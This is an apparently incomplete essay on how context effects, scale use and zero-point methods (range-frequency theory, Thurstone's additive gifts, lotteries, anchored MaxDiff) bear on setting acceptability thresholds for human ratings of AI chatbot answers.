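Suppose raters score answers from 1 to 7, and the instructions define 4 as the lowest acceptable score. Averaging the scores requires each step to cover the same difference in quality, but counting how many raters gave at least a 4 doesn't. Even if the step from 6 to 7 covers three times as much quality as the step from 1 to 2, the same answers count as acceptable as long as the boundary between 3 and 4 stays in place.

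The average can also hide how many raters accept an answer. Two ratings of 4 have the same average as a 1 and a 7, but both raters accept the answer in the first case and only one does in the second.

A count of acceptances provides the zero point needed to decide whether to return or withhold an answer, and it doesn't require a ratio scale or even an interval scale. The count doesn't show how bad the rejected answers are, which also matters when a hospital decides whether to release its chatbot.

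The boundaries between categories have to stay in the same place from one rating to the next, and ratings alone may not show whether they do. If every boundary rises by 0.5, the ratings change exactly as they would if every answer became worse by 0.5. Chen and colleagues found that the share of "both are bad" votes on Chatbot Arena rose for models that hadn't changed, which suggests that voters' standards rose. Without outputs of fixed quality, a developer couldn't have distinguished higher standards from worse answers. The other items a rater sees can also shift a boundary within a single session.

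The boundary must also mean the same thing on different prompts. A rater who thinks "acceptable, for such a hard question" is using a lower boundary for difficult prompts, which brings back a separate unknown constant for each prompt. The rating question therefore has to be about a use whose standard doesn't change with difficulty, for example whether a doctor could send the answer to a patient unedited.

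## How far do ratings depend on what else the rater has seen?

A doctor who has just read twenty dangerous chatbot answers may accept one that is merely careless, but might have rejected it after twenty excellent ones. Psychologists call this a context effect. If what counts as "acceptable" depends on the rest of the batch, a rating only shows how an output compares with the others, which paired comparisons already show.

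In an influential theory of context effects from the 1940s, Harry Helson proposed that people judge each item against a neutral point, the adaptation level, which is a weighted average of what they have met so far. A medium-weight box feels light to someone who has spent the morning lifting heavy ones. Similarly, seeing a batch of better answers should raise a rater's neutral point and lower the rating they give to the same answer.

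An average ignores how the items are spread out. Around 1960, the psychologist Allen Parducci had people judge sets of items that had the same mean but differed in their median or in the midpoint between the smallest and largest item. The judgments differed between the sets, which Helson's theory could not explain.

### Range and rank

Parducci's own account, range-frequency theory, combines two habits. People divide the range between the worst and best items into equal parts, one for each category. They also try to use every category equally often. The judgment J is a compromise between the two:

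J = w · R + (1 − w) · F

R is the item's position in the range, from 0 for the worst item to 1 for the best. F is the share of the other items that the item outranks. The weight w is usually about 0.5, but rises when the experimenter draws attention to the ends of the range. On a seven-point scale, the rating is 1 + 6J.

Suppose two batches of outputs each run from 0 to 100 in quality, and both include the same output with a quality of 60, so R is 0.6 in each. In the first batch, it outranks 90% of the outputs, so J is 0.75 and the rating is 5.5. In the second, it outranks only 30%, so J is 0.45 and the rating is 3.7. A hospital that accepts answers rated 4 or higher would accept this output in the first batch and reject it in the second.

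The second habit, using each category equally often, can lead raters to give identical items different ratings. For example, if 10 of 25 squares share the smallest size, a rater who uses each of five size categories five times will rate half of those 10 squares 1 and the other half 2.

Average ratings also behave strangely under this theory. Some outputs rank high and others low, so F always averages one half, and the average judgment for a batch comes to

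average J = 0.5 + w · (mean quality − midpoint of the range) / range

If every output improves by 20 points, the mean and the midpoint rise together, so the average rating stays the same. Removing the worst outputs can lower it. Suppose a system's outputs range in quality from 0 to 100 with a mean of 70, which gives an average rating of 4.6. If the developer then fixes the worst failures, so that quality ranges from 60 to 100 with a mean of 75, the average rating falls to 3.6.

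Real raters are unlikely to be this extreme, because they also remember things from outside the batch. In a simulated gambling game that Parducci ran with Herbert Marsh in the 1970s, players could win up to $200 but never lost more than $100. They rated the largest win "very, very satisfying" but the largest loss only "moderately dissatisfying". They seemed to assume that a game with $200 wins could also have had $200 losses. The range they used for comparison therefore included outcomes they had never seen, and breaking even still separated satisfying outcomes from dissatisfying ones.

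The squares of dots that Mellers and Birnbaum used for magnitude estimation also provide a test of the theory. Another 520 students rated how dark the squares were, some on a scale from 1 to 5 and others from 1 to 100. If darkness rises with the logarithm of the number of dots, the 40-dot square has an R of 0.6 in both sets. With equal weights, the theory predicts that it will be rated 3.8 out of 5 in the set where it is third darkest and 2.8 in the set where it is eighth darkest. The students' ratings followed the general pattern predicted. Telling them to give the lightest square the lowest rating and the darkest square the highest made little difference. The effect also remained large on the 100-point scale, although Parducci had found that extra categories reduce it.

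### Does context change the impression or only the number?

A square might get a lower darkness rating among dark squares because it looks lighter there, or because the rater is saving high numbers for the darker ones. To find out which, Mellers and Birnbaum had other students judge the "differences" and "ratios" between pairs of squares. If the surrounding squares had changed how dark each one looked, they should also have changed the order of these judgments. The darkness values estimated from the pairs were the same in both sets, so context seems to have affected only how the students turned impressions into numbers.

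This is reassuring for paired comparisons of answers to one prompt, which a rater can make without using numbers, but less so for comparisons between different kinds of things. In a third experiment, students compared the darkness of squares with the size of circles, and the estimated darkness of a square now depended on the other squares in the set. Perhaps people compare how dark a square is for a square with how large a circle is for a circle. A rater who compares a poem with a piece of tax advice may likewise judge each against others of its kind. If so, comparisons across prompts, which could link the separate scales of a reward model, would depend on which other poems and tax advice the rater had seen.

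### When each prompt brings its own context

Even a single item can suggest a context. In 1999 Birnbaum asked one group of people to rate how large the number 9 is, from 1 ("very very small") to 10 ("very very large"), and another group to rate 221 on the same scale. On average, 9 received the higher rating. Birnbaum's explanation was that 9 makes people think of single-digit numbers, among which it is large, while 221 makes them think of three-digit numbers, among which it is small.

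Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2019), in *Illusory inconsistencies in judgment*, repeated the experiment and got the same result. But the order reversed when they changed the response scale:

| Response scale | Average rating of 9 | Average rating of 221 |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers from 1 to 10 | 6.10 | 4.51 |
| Slider without numbers, recorded as 1 to 10 | 2.61 | 3.79 |
| Numbers from 1 to 1,000 | 29 | 218 |

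On the original scale, 60 of the 110 people who rated the size of the number 9 answered "9". They had apparently taken the rating scale for the set of numbers under discussion, a mistake nobody could make with 221 because it wasn't on the scale. Birnbaum's famous finding that 9 is rated larger than 221 when different people judge each number is therefore mostly an artifact of the rating scale.

Leong and colleagues still found support for the general idea, however. Using the slider, people rated 9 as larger than 009 (2.43 versus 1.94), probably because the zeros suggest three-digit numbers. They also rated −2 as larger than 2 (2.37 versus 1.58), because anyone judging −2 has to think of negative numbers, which makes it seem less small. Ratings from separate groups can therefore put two items in an order that no single person would defend.

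Prompts probably have similar effects. Suppose two answers both have quality 60, but one responds to an easy question, where the rater expects answers between 50 and 100, and the other to a hard question, where the rater expects answers between 0 and 70. If each answer's rank matches its position in the range, the rater gives the first answer 2.2 out of 7 and the second 6.1.

The size of this effect for AI outputs is unknown. Leong and colleagues warn that it is hard to guess which items will bring different contexts to mind, since the numbers 9 and 221 looked like an obvious case. A developer can reduce the risk by having the same people rate answers to many kinds of prompt, but they may still grade each answer relative to what they expect for that kind of prompt.

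### Why people can label only a few levels

Experiments on absolute identification give reason to doubt that raters could learn fixed levels of quality, even with plenty of practice and feedback. In a typical experiment, a listener hears one of ten tones that differ only in loudness, says which one it was, and is then told the right answer. The same ten tones recur in random order.

Researchers measure performance in bits. Perfectly identifying two equally common tones takes one bit, four tones take two bits, and eight take three. Stewart, Brown and Chater (2005), in *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment*, collected estimates of the most that people achieve, however many items the set contains:

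| What people identify | Limit in bits | Equivalent number of perfectly identified levels |
|---|---|---|
| Saltiness of a solution | 1.7 | 3 |
| Pitch of a tone | 1.6 to 2.3 | 3 to 5 |
| Loudness of a tone | 1.9 to 2.2 | 4 to 5 |
| Length of a line | 2.4 to 3.0 | 5 to 8 |
| Hue | 3.1 to 3.5 | 9 to 11 |

Listeners almost never confuse two neighbouring tones when those are the only two in the experiment, but they often confuse the same two in a larger set, so poor hearing can't explain the limit for tones. Spacing the tones further apart hardly helps. In one experiment, listeners identified pitches about equally well whether the set ran from 420 to 563 hertz or from 363 to 652 hertz.

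The difficulty therefore seems to be in turning an impression into a label. One theory is that people remember the two ends of the range and estimate how many steps an item is from an end. Each step adds some error, which would explain why people do best near the ends and worst in the middle. Another theory is that choosing a label adds a fixed amount of noise however far apart the items are, so people confuse neighbouring items more often when there are more labels. Practice usually helps only a little, though one study found larger improvements.

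These limits apply to items that differ in a single respect. AI outputs differ in many ways, which should make particular outputs easier to recognise. But a rater who gives one number for overall quality has to reduce those differences to one dimension, so a rater is unlikely to be able to use anything close to 100 levels of a 100-point scale consistently. Accepting or rejecting an output requires only two levels, which is well within the limit, but even two categories can be unstable.

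### The pull of the previous item

In these experiments, people tend to judge each item as closer to the previous one than it really is, which psychologists call assimilation. Items further back have a smaller effect in the opposite direction, called contrast. For example, a medium tone seems a little louder than it is right after a very loud tone, but slightly quieter than it is if the very loud tone came several places earlier. Stewart and colleagues knew of no absolute identification experiment that had looked for strong sequence effects and failed to find them.

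Asking people for an explicit comparison does not remove the problem if they have to compare from memory. In *A Memory Model of Sequential Effects in Scaling Tasks*, Lockhead and King (1983) played tones between 51 and 80 decibels to two people, who judged how many times as loud each tone was as the one before. When a tone was repeated, the right answer was 1, but the average answer was 0.3 at 52 decibels and 2.35 at 74 decibels.

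Lockhead and King suggest that each tone shifts in memory toward the tones before it. Most tones are louder than 52 decibels, so people remember a quiet tone as louder than it was, and when the same tone is played again, it seems quieter. The reverse happens with loud tones. Raters who read two long reports one after the other may have a similar problem, though those who can look back and forth between two short answers depend less on memory.

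### Does absolute judgment exist at all?

Stewart and colleagues proposed that people in these experiments don't use lasting memories of loudness or length. In their relative judgment model, a listener estimates the difference between the current tone and the previous one, then adds it to the correct answer for the previous tone. If the last tone was number 4 and this one seems three steps louder, the listener answers 7.

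The model explains sequence effects by assuming that people partly confuse the latest difference with earlier ones. Leaving out noise and anything more than two tones back, the answer is

answer = Sₙ₋₁ + (Sₙ − Sₙ₋₁) + α · (Sₙ₋₁ − Sₙ₋₂)

where Sₙ is the true number of the current tone, Sₙ₋₁ and Sₙ₋₂ are the numbers of the two tones before it, and α measures the confusion. This simplifies to

answer = Sₙ + α · Sₙ₋₁ − α · Sₙ₋₂

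The previous tone has a plus sign, which produces assimilation, and the one before it has a minus sign, which produces contrast. Suppose α is 0.2 and the tones are numbers 3, 8 and 5. The listener answers 6 to the last tone instead of 5 because the 8 raises the answer. If the first tone had been number 10 instead of 3, the answer would have been 4.6. The full model also adds noise when a difference is converted into an answer, which explains why people can label only a few levels.

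Some evidence for the model comes from an experiment that played eight levels of loudness at random as a pure tone or a hiss. When the kind of sound changed, the previous sound had less influence on the answer. Accuracy also fell, whereas it should have improved if that influence were merely a bias in an otherwise absolute judgment. The drop makes sense if people need the previous sound for comparison, since a tone is harder to compare with a hiss than with another tone.

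Stewart and Gordon Brown also tested the case closest to accepting or rejecting an output, by having people sort tones into two categories, low and high. Remembering a single boundary would have made this easy, but accuracy was high only when people could tell a tone's category by comparing it with the previous tone, as when it was lower than one they already knew was low.

In 2007 Scott Brown, A. A. J. Marley and Yves Lacouture pointed out that the model conflicted with data Lacouture had collected. The model predicted poor accuracy after a large jump, such as from the shortest line to the longest, because many answers are then possible, but people were especially accurate after the largest jumps. Changing the model's settings to fit this result made it fail to reproduce another well-established one.

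Stewart (2007), in *Absolute Identification Is Relative*, replied that the critics had used settings estimated from summary graphs. When Stewart fitted the model to every answer in four data sets, it did predict higher accuracy after large jumps, but it underestimated the increase. The fit improved when Stewart changed the model so that people could compare an item with the one two places back if that item was much closer than the previous one. Stewart acknowledged that if people could use any earlier item, the model would include lasting memories. Relative and absolute judgment would then be two ends of a continuum.

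Another dispute was about unequally spaced items. If the second tone is far above the first but the third is only slightly above the second, "one step" has no fixed size, so critics argued that people must remember the levels themselves. Stewart and Matthews (2009), in *Relative Judgment and Knowledge of the Category Structure*, answered that people can learn the gaps from comparisons alone. A version of the model that included the gap sizes fitted the data nearly as well as SAMBA, the critics' model. But the two sides disagree about whether knowing the gaps counts as absolute memory, so this test is hard to use against either of them.

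Later evidence has been somewhat less favourable to relative judgment. The model implies that contrast should weaken after a longer pause between items, because memories of earlier differences fade, but it appears to grow. In *Relative judgement is relatively difficult*, Guest, Adelman and Kent (2016) tested the supposed comparisons directly by asking people how many steps each line was from the previous one. People did this poorly, and the pattern of their successes predicted the opposite of what happens in identification. When people matched a line to one of eight others on the screen, their errors resembled those in identification. Guest and colleagues conclude that people probably compare each item with remembered examples. But they describe the overall evidence as only slightly against relative judgment, and an explicit question about steps may be harder than whatever people do spontaneously.

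Some kind of lasting memory must exist. When Lawrence Ward and Gregory Lockhead made a whole set of sounds louder or quieter from one day to the next, people's judgments were biased toward the previous day's labels. Stewart and colleagues accept that such memories may exist but be too vague to identify items. Srivastava called the question unanswered after three decades of work and proposed a third account, in which people remember earlier comparisons (*Memory of relative magnitude judgments informs absolute identification*, 2017).

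For a developer who needs a stable threshold for acceptable output, what raters remember matters more than whether a model of their judgment is called "absolute" or "relative". SAMBA counts as partly absolute, but the reference points people remember in it are the ends of the current experiment's range, so their judgments still depend on the batch. Remembered examples would be more useful because raters could use the same ones across batches.

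Listeners in these experiments learned the right answer after every judgment, but raters of AI outputs usually don't. However, raters can use knowledge of a kind that nobody has about the loudness of a tone. For example, a pharmacist who knows the daily limit for paracetamol can reject an overdose whatever the previous answer recommended. Context should matter most for qualities without such a limit, such as clarity, tone or usefulness.

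### Synthetic speech and the stretching scale

Engineers who build synthetic voices have measured how context affects ratings of machine output. Their standard test, the mean opinion score, averages many listeners' ratings from 1 ("very bad") to 5 ("very good"). In *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, Cooper and Yamagishi (2023) examined listeners' tendency to use the whole scale regardless of how good the samples are.

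One study started with a large test in which 304 listeners rated 187 systems, including some recordings of human speech. It then ran four new tests with 200 new listeners, using only the best 93, 46, 23 or 11 systems. The samples were the same, but in each new test at least one system scored about a point lower, and the largest drop was 1.28 points. No sample from the best 11 systems had received a 1 in the original test, but listeners who heard only those systems gave many 1s. A cut-off set in the original test could therefore have rejected some of the best voices in the 11-system test.

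Listeners who heard only good systems didn't fully stretch their scores across the scale. They still gave high scores more often than low ones, which Cooper and Yamagishi take as a sign that people keep some sense of absolute quality. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because five of the best 11 systems were recordings of people, and range-frequency theory would also predict plenty of high scores with so many excellent samples near the top of the range.

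The stretching can help when the goal is to rank systems. Among the best 11, only two pairs had statistically significant differences in the original test, compared with 25 pairs when those 11 were tested alone. The narrower test therefore showed more clearly which voices were better but gave a misleading idea of how good they were.

Scores for the same system can also fall as the technology improves. Tacotron 2, a speech system from Google, scored 4.53 in its original paper in 2018, 4.20 in a study from 2020 and 3.01 in one from 2022. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the listeners, sentences and training data differed. Cooper and Yamagishi describe a more direct test, in which researchers had three systems from 2013 rated again alongside four modern ones. The old systems' scores fell by a full point, but their order stayed the same. One difference between them was no longer significant,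 probably because their scores covered a smaller part of the scale when better voices were included.

### What is known about ratings of language models

Few researchers seem to have run this kind of experiment on human ratings of language model outputs, even in 2025 and 2026. On Chatbot Arena, "both are bad" votes rose for models that hadn't changed, which fits the same pattern, since voters were seeing better answers elsewhere. But the rise took many months, and the voters and their questions may also have changed in that time, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the other answers in a batch.

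Ratings of human-written texts hint that scores depend on what the rater has just seen. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), an annotator scoring texts for subjectivity reported that a run of very subjective texts made them notice objectivity more, so that they usually scored the texts that followed lower. Each annotator saw the texts in a different random order, so context may explain some of the disagreement between them. One annotator's impression does not show how large the effect was, but the paper cites similar effects in ratings of emotional intensity, product reviews and hate speech.

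Developers also use language models as judges, and *AMEL* (2026) tested whether a model's earlier verdicts affect its later ones by having it judge 21 items in one conversation. When the clearly good items came first and the clearly bad ones last, the chance of a "no" rose from 7% to 100% by the fourteenth item. *AMEL* treats this as drift, but a perfect judge would also say "no" more often as the items got worse. When good and bad items alternated, the model said "no" too often overall, but the bias did not grow along the sequence. These results are weak evidence about AI judges and no direct evidence about people.

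Researchers who are aware of order effects usually try to prevent them rather than measure them. *Contrastive ESA* (2026), which tests a way for people to rate several translations at once, shuffles the documents and lets annotators go back and change earlier scores. Shuffling spreads order effects evenly, so that no system suffers just because its outputs tend to follow excellent ones. But it can't keep raters' standard of what is acceptable fixed. If nearly all the translations in a batch are excellent, raters may reject an adequate one whatever the order.

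## How can a zero point be recovered from comparisons?

Ratings can include a threshold, but raters may shift it depending on what else is in the batch. Comparisons between answers to the same prompt are less vulnerable to this, but they have no zero point. Psychologists and market researchers have found ways to recover one by adding options to the comparison, such as two items together or the choice of taking nothing.

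*Comparative judgments as an alternative to ratings* (Ulf Böckenholt, 2004) describes the lack of a zero point as the one weakness that all comparative methods share. This weakness matters most when a researcher wants to know how people differ, because two raters can make the same choices even if one would use both answers and the other would use neither.

Böckenholt presents three methods that may locate the zero point, and relies on comparing nested models, where one model is a special case of the other because it makes an extra assumption. If the general model fits people's choices no better, the analyst can keep the assumption and any zero point that follows from it.

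### Adding gifts together

Thurstone wanted a zero point because he was interested in purchases. He described the value of a purchase as the value of the object, which is normally positive, plus the value of the price, which is negative. On a scale with an arbitrary zero, the sign of this sum would depend on where the analyst placed the zero.

In the early 1950s, Thurstone's laboratory asked several hundred people which of various objects they would prefer as a birthday present. Some questions offered a choice between two single gifts. Others offered a choice between a pair of gifts, A and B, and a single gift, C. Thurstone assumed that a pair of gifts is worth the sum of their separate values. He and Lyle Jones published the method in 1957.

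Assuming that a pair's score equals the sum of the two separate scores is enough to fix the zero. Adding 10 to every score leaves all the predicted choices the same. But it raises the pair's score by 10 and the sum by 20, so the two can be equal for only one choice of zero.

Suppose the choices give A a score of 1.0, B a score of 0.6 and the pair a score of 2.4, all counted from an arbitrary starting point. If the true zero is at z on this scale, the true values are 1.0 − z, 0.6 − z and 2.4 − z, and additivity requires

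(1.0 − z) + (0.6 − z) = 2.4 − z

so z = 1.0 + 0.6 − 2.4 = −0.8. The true zero is 0.8 below the arbitrary one. A is therefore worth 1.8, B is worth 1.4, and the pair is worth 3.2.

Thurstone's method can't turn a unanimous choice into a distance, so it doesn't help to ask people whether they would rather have a gift or nothing. Nearly everyone would take a free umbrella over nothing. People do disagree about whether two small gifts are better than one large one, so the method can measure those choices.

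With only one pair, the analyst can always find a zero that makes the values add up. Four gifts make six pairs, and each pair gives its own estimate of the zero. If the estimates differ by more than chance would explain, the values don't add. Thurstone reported that the experiment had located the zero and shown that subjective values are additive. He had expected the values to add because he thought diminishing returns would hardly be noticeable with only four or five different objects.

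### When values don't add up

A second gift is often worth less to someone who already has the first. Suppose A and B are worth 1.8 and 1.4, as above, but the pair is worth only 2.7 instead of 3.2. On the arbitrary scale, the pair scores 1.9, and the formula gives a zero of −0.3 instead of −0.8. Every gift seems to be worth 0.5 less than it is, and one that is really worth 0.3 seems worse than nothing. Gifts that go well together, such as a camera and a tripod, cause the opposite error, making every gift seem worth more than it is.

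Comparing the estimates from different pairs does not always reveal the problem. If each pair loses the same 0.5, all six estimates will give the same wrong zero.

In *Measurement of subjective values*, Harold Gulliksen (1956) used people's food preferences to test four laws for predicting the value of a combination from the values of its parts. One was the additive law. In the other three, value grows ever more slowly as the total amount increases, following its square root, following its logarithm, or approaching a ceiling. The law with a ceiling, which Gulliksen calls negative exponential, fitted best, but not markedly better than the others.

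Laws that fit about equally well can put the zero in different places, which is a problem for anyone who needs it. The table below applies simple versions of three of the laws to the scores from the first example (1.0, 0.6 and 2.4). The last column gives the value of another gift whose score is −1.0.

| Law | Value of the pair | Position of the zero | Value of A | Value of a gift with a score of −1.0 |
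|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | A + B | −0.8 | 1.8 | −0.2 |
| Ceiling, 10 units above zero | A + B − A·B/10 | −1.2 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| Square root | √(A² + B²) | −3.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

Under the additive law, people would rather have nothing than the last gift, but under the other two they would be glad to get it. Choices among many pairs can help show which law is right, since their predictions differ more for some pairs than for others. But Gulliksen's result suggests that real preferences may not separate the laws clearly.

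### Gambling on a gift

A lottery can locate the zero point without asking anyone to value two gifts together. In *A Rational Origin Obtained by the Method of Contingent Paired Comparisons*, Shuford, Jones and Bock (1960) had people choose between lotteries for birthday gifts and measured each gift's value relative to receiving nothing.

The simplest version of the idea is a choice between gift B for certain and a lottery that gives gift A with probability p and otherwise nothing. According to expected utility theory, the standard economic account of choice under risk, the lottery is worth p times the value of A, because the "nothing" adds zero. Suppose people find the two options equally attractive when p is 78%. Then B is worth 0.78 times as much as A. Ordinary comparisons have already shown that A is worth 0.4 more than B, so

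A = 0.4 / (1 − 0.78) = 1.8

and B is worth 1.4, the same values as before.

Shuford and colleagues got a meaningful zero because they measured each gift against receiving nothing. Lotteries alone don't provide one, since choices between gambles on various sums of money give only an interval scale. Ivan Moscati, a historian of economics, describes two earlier experiments that used such choices to measure the utility of money, one by Mosteller and Nogee in 1948 and 1949 and the other by Davidson, Suppes and Siegel in 1954.

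They used four gifts from the earlier experiment with pairs, and both methods gave the same zero and the same unit. This is useful evidence because the methods depend on different assumptions. Diminishing returns would distort the zero from pairs, but not the zero from lotteries, in which nobody has to combine the values of two gifts. The agreement therefore suggests that Thurstone was right to expect little distortion, at least for these gifts. The evidence is limited, however, because it covers only four gifts and Jones worked on both experiments.

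The assumption behind lotteries also fails in some cases. Many people prefer a guaranteed prize to an 80% chance of a somewhat larger one, but prefer a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller one. Expected utility theory rules this out, because both choices depend on whether the smaller prize is worth more than 80% of the larger one. Researchers often explain this pattern, known as the Allais paradox, by a special attraction to certainty. If people wouldn't give up a guaranteed B for anything less than a 90% chance of A, the formula above would value A at 4.0 instead of 1.8 and put the zero at −3.0. All gifts would then seem better than they are. Offering a lottery on both sides, as Shuford and colleagues did, at least avoids comparing a gamble with a sure thing.

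### Adding a threshold to best-worst choices

Market researchers use best-worst scaling, also called MaxDiff, in which a person sees about four items and picks the best and the worst. This gives more information than a single choice between two items, but only about the items' order.

Jordan Louviere, who invented best-worst scaling, added a second question to each set. After picking the most and least important of four features, the person says whether all four are important, none are, or only some are. *Anchored Scaling in MaxDiff Using Dual Response* (Orme, 2009) explains and tests this procedure.

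The analyst treats the threshold between "important" and "not important" as an extra item with a score fixed at zero. If the person answers "all", all four features rank above the threshold. If the answer is "none", they all rank below it, and if it is "some", the best feature ranks above it and the worst below. The analyst then fits all the choices together, using an extension of the Bradley-Terry model that handles more than two items. Features with positive scores are above the threshold, and those with negative scores are below it.

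A "some" answer leaves it unclear whether each of the two middle items is above or below the zero point. Orme prefers sets of four to larger sets partly because people answer "some" more often when a set has more items.

Orme, who works for a company that sells survey software, tested the method on 24 features of fast-food drive-throughs. First, 111 people made ordinary best-worst choices covering all 24. Orme then gave the 12 highest-scoring features to one new group and the 12 lowest-scoring to another. Because no one in the new groups saw features from both halves, ordinary best-worst choices could not have shown which half was more important. The same problem arises when a reward model scores answers to different prompts.

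The threshold question connected the two halves. With 54 people in each group, all 12 top features scored above all 12 bottom ones, and the new scores accounted for 95% of the variation in the original scores. The extra question added only about three seconds per set.

This result is encouraging given how strongly context affects ratings. Across the whole test, people who saw the top features called all four important in 44% of sets, compared with 16% for people who saw the bottom features. If people judged importance only relative to the features in front of them, both groups would have answered the threshold question similarly. The threshold may still have moved somewhat between the groups, but not enough to mix up the top and bottom halves of the features.

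The groups in that test were samples of the same population, so their average thresholds should have been similar, but individuals can differ much more. Orme notes that one person's idea of "important" may not match another's, and therefore calls the scores "anchored" rather than "absolute". Best-worst scaling originally avoided this problem, as paired comparison does, but adding the threshold question brings it back.

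People also differ in how consistently they choose, so a careless person's scores are closer together. This mainly affects the scale of the scores rather than which ones are above zero, because multiplying a person's scores by a positive number doesn't change their signs.

### Hypothetical and real choices

When the question is about buying, researchers can check whether people act on the thresholds they report. Schramm and Lichters (2024), in *Incentive alignment in anchored MaxDiff yields superior predictive validity*, did so with 448 people in Germany who were interested in PlayStation 5 games. Each person saw 16 games with their prices, in 16 sets of four, and picked the games they were most and least likely to buy from each set.

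Half of the participants also answered a threshold question after each set, saying whether they would buy all, some or none of the four games. The other half finished all the sets and then said which games they would buy. Within each half, some people made hypothetical choices, while others knew that any of their answers might count. One participant in 40 would win a prize worth €55. If the answer selected for a winner was a purchase, the winner received the game and €55 minus its price.

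Everyone then made further choices for which the stakes were real, and in which they could decline to buy. Schramm and Lichters used the earlier answers to predict these choices:

| | Real stakes in the survey | Hypothetical survey |
|---|---|---|
| Choices predicted correctly, threshold question after each set | 66% | 50% |
| Choices predicted correctly, threshold question at the end | 64% | 46% |
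| Purchase predicted, but the person bought nothing | 10% | 22% |

The opposite error, where the survey predicted no purchase but the person bought a game, occurred in only 1% to 5% of choices, and its rate did not differ significantly between real and hypothetical surveys. People whose answers had no consequences therefore set their threshold for buying too low.

The errors could lead a shop to stock the wrong games. Schramm and Lichters calculated from each survey which three games would give the most customers at least one game they were willing to buy. *Call of Duty* was among the three in both surveys with real stakes, but in neither of the hypothetical ones. The estimated share of customers who would find a game they were willing to buy was also about 8 percentage points higher in the hypothetical surveys.

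The two kinds of threshold question predicted real choices about equally well, but they produced different estimates of the threshold. Schramm and Lichters converted the scores into average chances of being chosen, with "buy nothing" as a 17th option. When the question followed each set, "buy nothing" ranked first in the survey with real stakes and second in the hypothetical one. When the question came at the end, it ranked fifth in the survey with real stakes and thirteenth in the hypothetical one. An analyst who asked only after each set might conclude that customers didn't much like the games, while one who asked only at the end might conclude that most of the games were worth selling.

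One possible reason is that people answered "some" in about two thirds of the sets with real stakes and slightly more often in the hypothetical ones, and that answer gives little information about the games in the middle. Inconsistency may also have contributed. About 70% of the people who answered after each set contradicted themselves at least once, by counting a game as one they would buy in one set but not in another. The figure is high partly because each of the 16 games appeared in four sets and a single slip was enough. Still, it suggests that a developer should not rely on one threshold answer from one rater to decide whether an output is acceptable.

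### Which methods work for AI outputs?

The gift method doesn't work for answers to the same question. A user who has one correct answer about the daily limit for paracetamol gains almost nothing from a second, and may be worse off if the two disagree. If the second answer adds nothing, the pair is worth only as much as the better answer. Suppose answers A and B score 1.0 and 0.6. The pair then scores 1.0, and the formula puts the zero at

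z = 1.0 + 0.6 − 1.0 = 0.6

which is exactly the score of the weaker answer. The calculation would therefore declare the weaker answer worthless even if both were excellent. Pairing A with other answers would put the zero in other places, so a developer who tested several pairs would at least notice that something was wrong.

The values of answers to unrelated questions may be closer to additive. A user could choose between getting mediocre answers to both a tax question and a cooking question, and getting an excellent answer to the tax question but none to the cooking question. Even then, the values won't add if one of the answers is dangerous, since good cooking advice doesn't make up for medical advice that recommends a fatal dose. Because the choice already includes getting no answer to one of the questions, it is simpler to ask users to compare an answer with no answer directly.

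Asking raters to choose between an item and nothing works better for AI outputs than for birthday presents. Almost any gift is better than nothing, but a wrong answer about medicine can be much worse than no answer, so raters will sometimes choose no answer. The developer can include "no answer" as an item in the Bradley-Terry model and fix its score at zero. If raters prefer an answer to no answer 88% of the time, that answer's score is 2. If they prefer the 10-gram paracetamol answer to no answer only 5% of the time, its score is −2.9.

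These choices also fix the separate constant for each prompt. Once one answer to a prompt has a known distance from "none", ordinary comparisons can place the other answers on the same scale. The developer should pick an answer on which raters disagree, because unanimous rejection would show only that the answer is somewhere below zero. A reward model can also include "none" as an outside option.

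The question has to state what happens if the rater chooses "none". If a hospital's chatbot doesn't answer a patient's question about a drug, the patient might get no reply, or the system might pass the question to a nurse. A vague but harmless answer may be better than no reply but worse than waiting ten minutes for the nurse. If the hospital would pass the patient's question on, raters should compare the answer with waiting for the nurse. If they compare it with no reply instead, a score above zero only means that the answer is better than nothing, and the hospital may need a higher standard.

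Developers who already collect paired comparisons could add Louviere's question. When there are only two answers, the preference and the reply together show whether each answer is acceptable. If the rater prefers the first answer and says only one is acceptable, the first must be acceptable and the second unacceptable. The "both are bad" button on Chatbot Arena collects part of this information, but a vote for one answer doesn't show whether the other was acceptable too.

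The results for video games suggest that such verdicts should have consequences for the rater. The people in the hypothetical survey could imagine owning a game without paying for it, whereas people who rate AI outputs usually lose nothing by either accepting a bad answer or rejecting a good one. They may therefore be too lenient or too strict. A developer could check this by comparing ordinary ratings with decisions that people have to live with. For example, programmers could judge code they will have to maintain if they accept it.

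Lotteries over answers also make sense, and are less artificial than lotteries over gifts. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt on different occasions, so a hospital that releases a chatbot is already choosing a lottery. Its doctors could say how often the chatbot would have to give a dangerous answer before they would rather have no chatbot. Count no chatbot as 0 and a correct answer as 1, and suppose the doctors' limit is 5 dangerous answers in 100, with the other 95 correct. If D is the value of a dangerous answer, then

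0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × D = 0

so D is −19. In the doctors' judgment, a dangerous answer does 19 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. This gives the hospital both the zero and the unit it needs to decide on a release.

The estimate depends on how well the doctors can judge small risks. D would be −99 if they tolerated 1 dangerous answer in 100 and −19 if they tolerated 5, so doctors who are unsure which limit to set are unsure about the harm by a factor of about five. For a decision about a single answer, asking the doctors whether they would send it or pass the question to a nurse is easier and probably more reliable.

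## Can reference examples and written standards fix the line of acceptability?

Two doctors deciding whether to send a chatbot's answer or pass the question to a nurse may have different standards for what is acceptable, and either doctor's standard may change by next month. One remedy is to give them a fixed reference to judge against, which researchers call an anchor. It can be a sample answer, a description of a level of quality, or a professional's work on the same task.

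In research on decision-making, "anchor" also means an irrelevant number that biases later judgments, as the social security numbers did with the prices of keyboards. Both kinds of anchor pull judgments toward themselves. A good reference example is the same for every rater and also has a known degree of the quality being judged. If all the students had written down the same two digits, their prices would probably have agreed better without becoming more meaningful. So greater agreement among raters after a developer adds anchors doesn't show that the anchors are in the right place.

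### Fixed sounds and imagined extremes

Engineers who test audio compression use a good anchor and a bad one. In MUSHRA, a standard test from the International Telecommunication Union, a listener scores several unlabelled versions of a recording from 0 to 100 and can replay the original at any time. One version is the original itself, called the hidden reference. Another is a copy with no sound above 3,500 hertz, about as dull as an old telephone line. Most of the others come from the systems under test.

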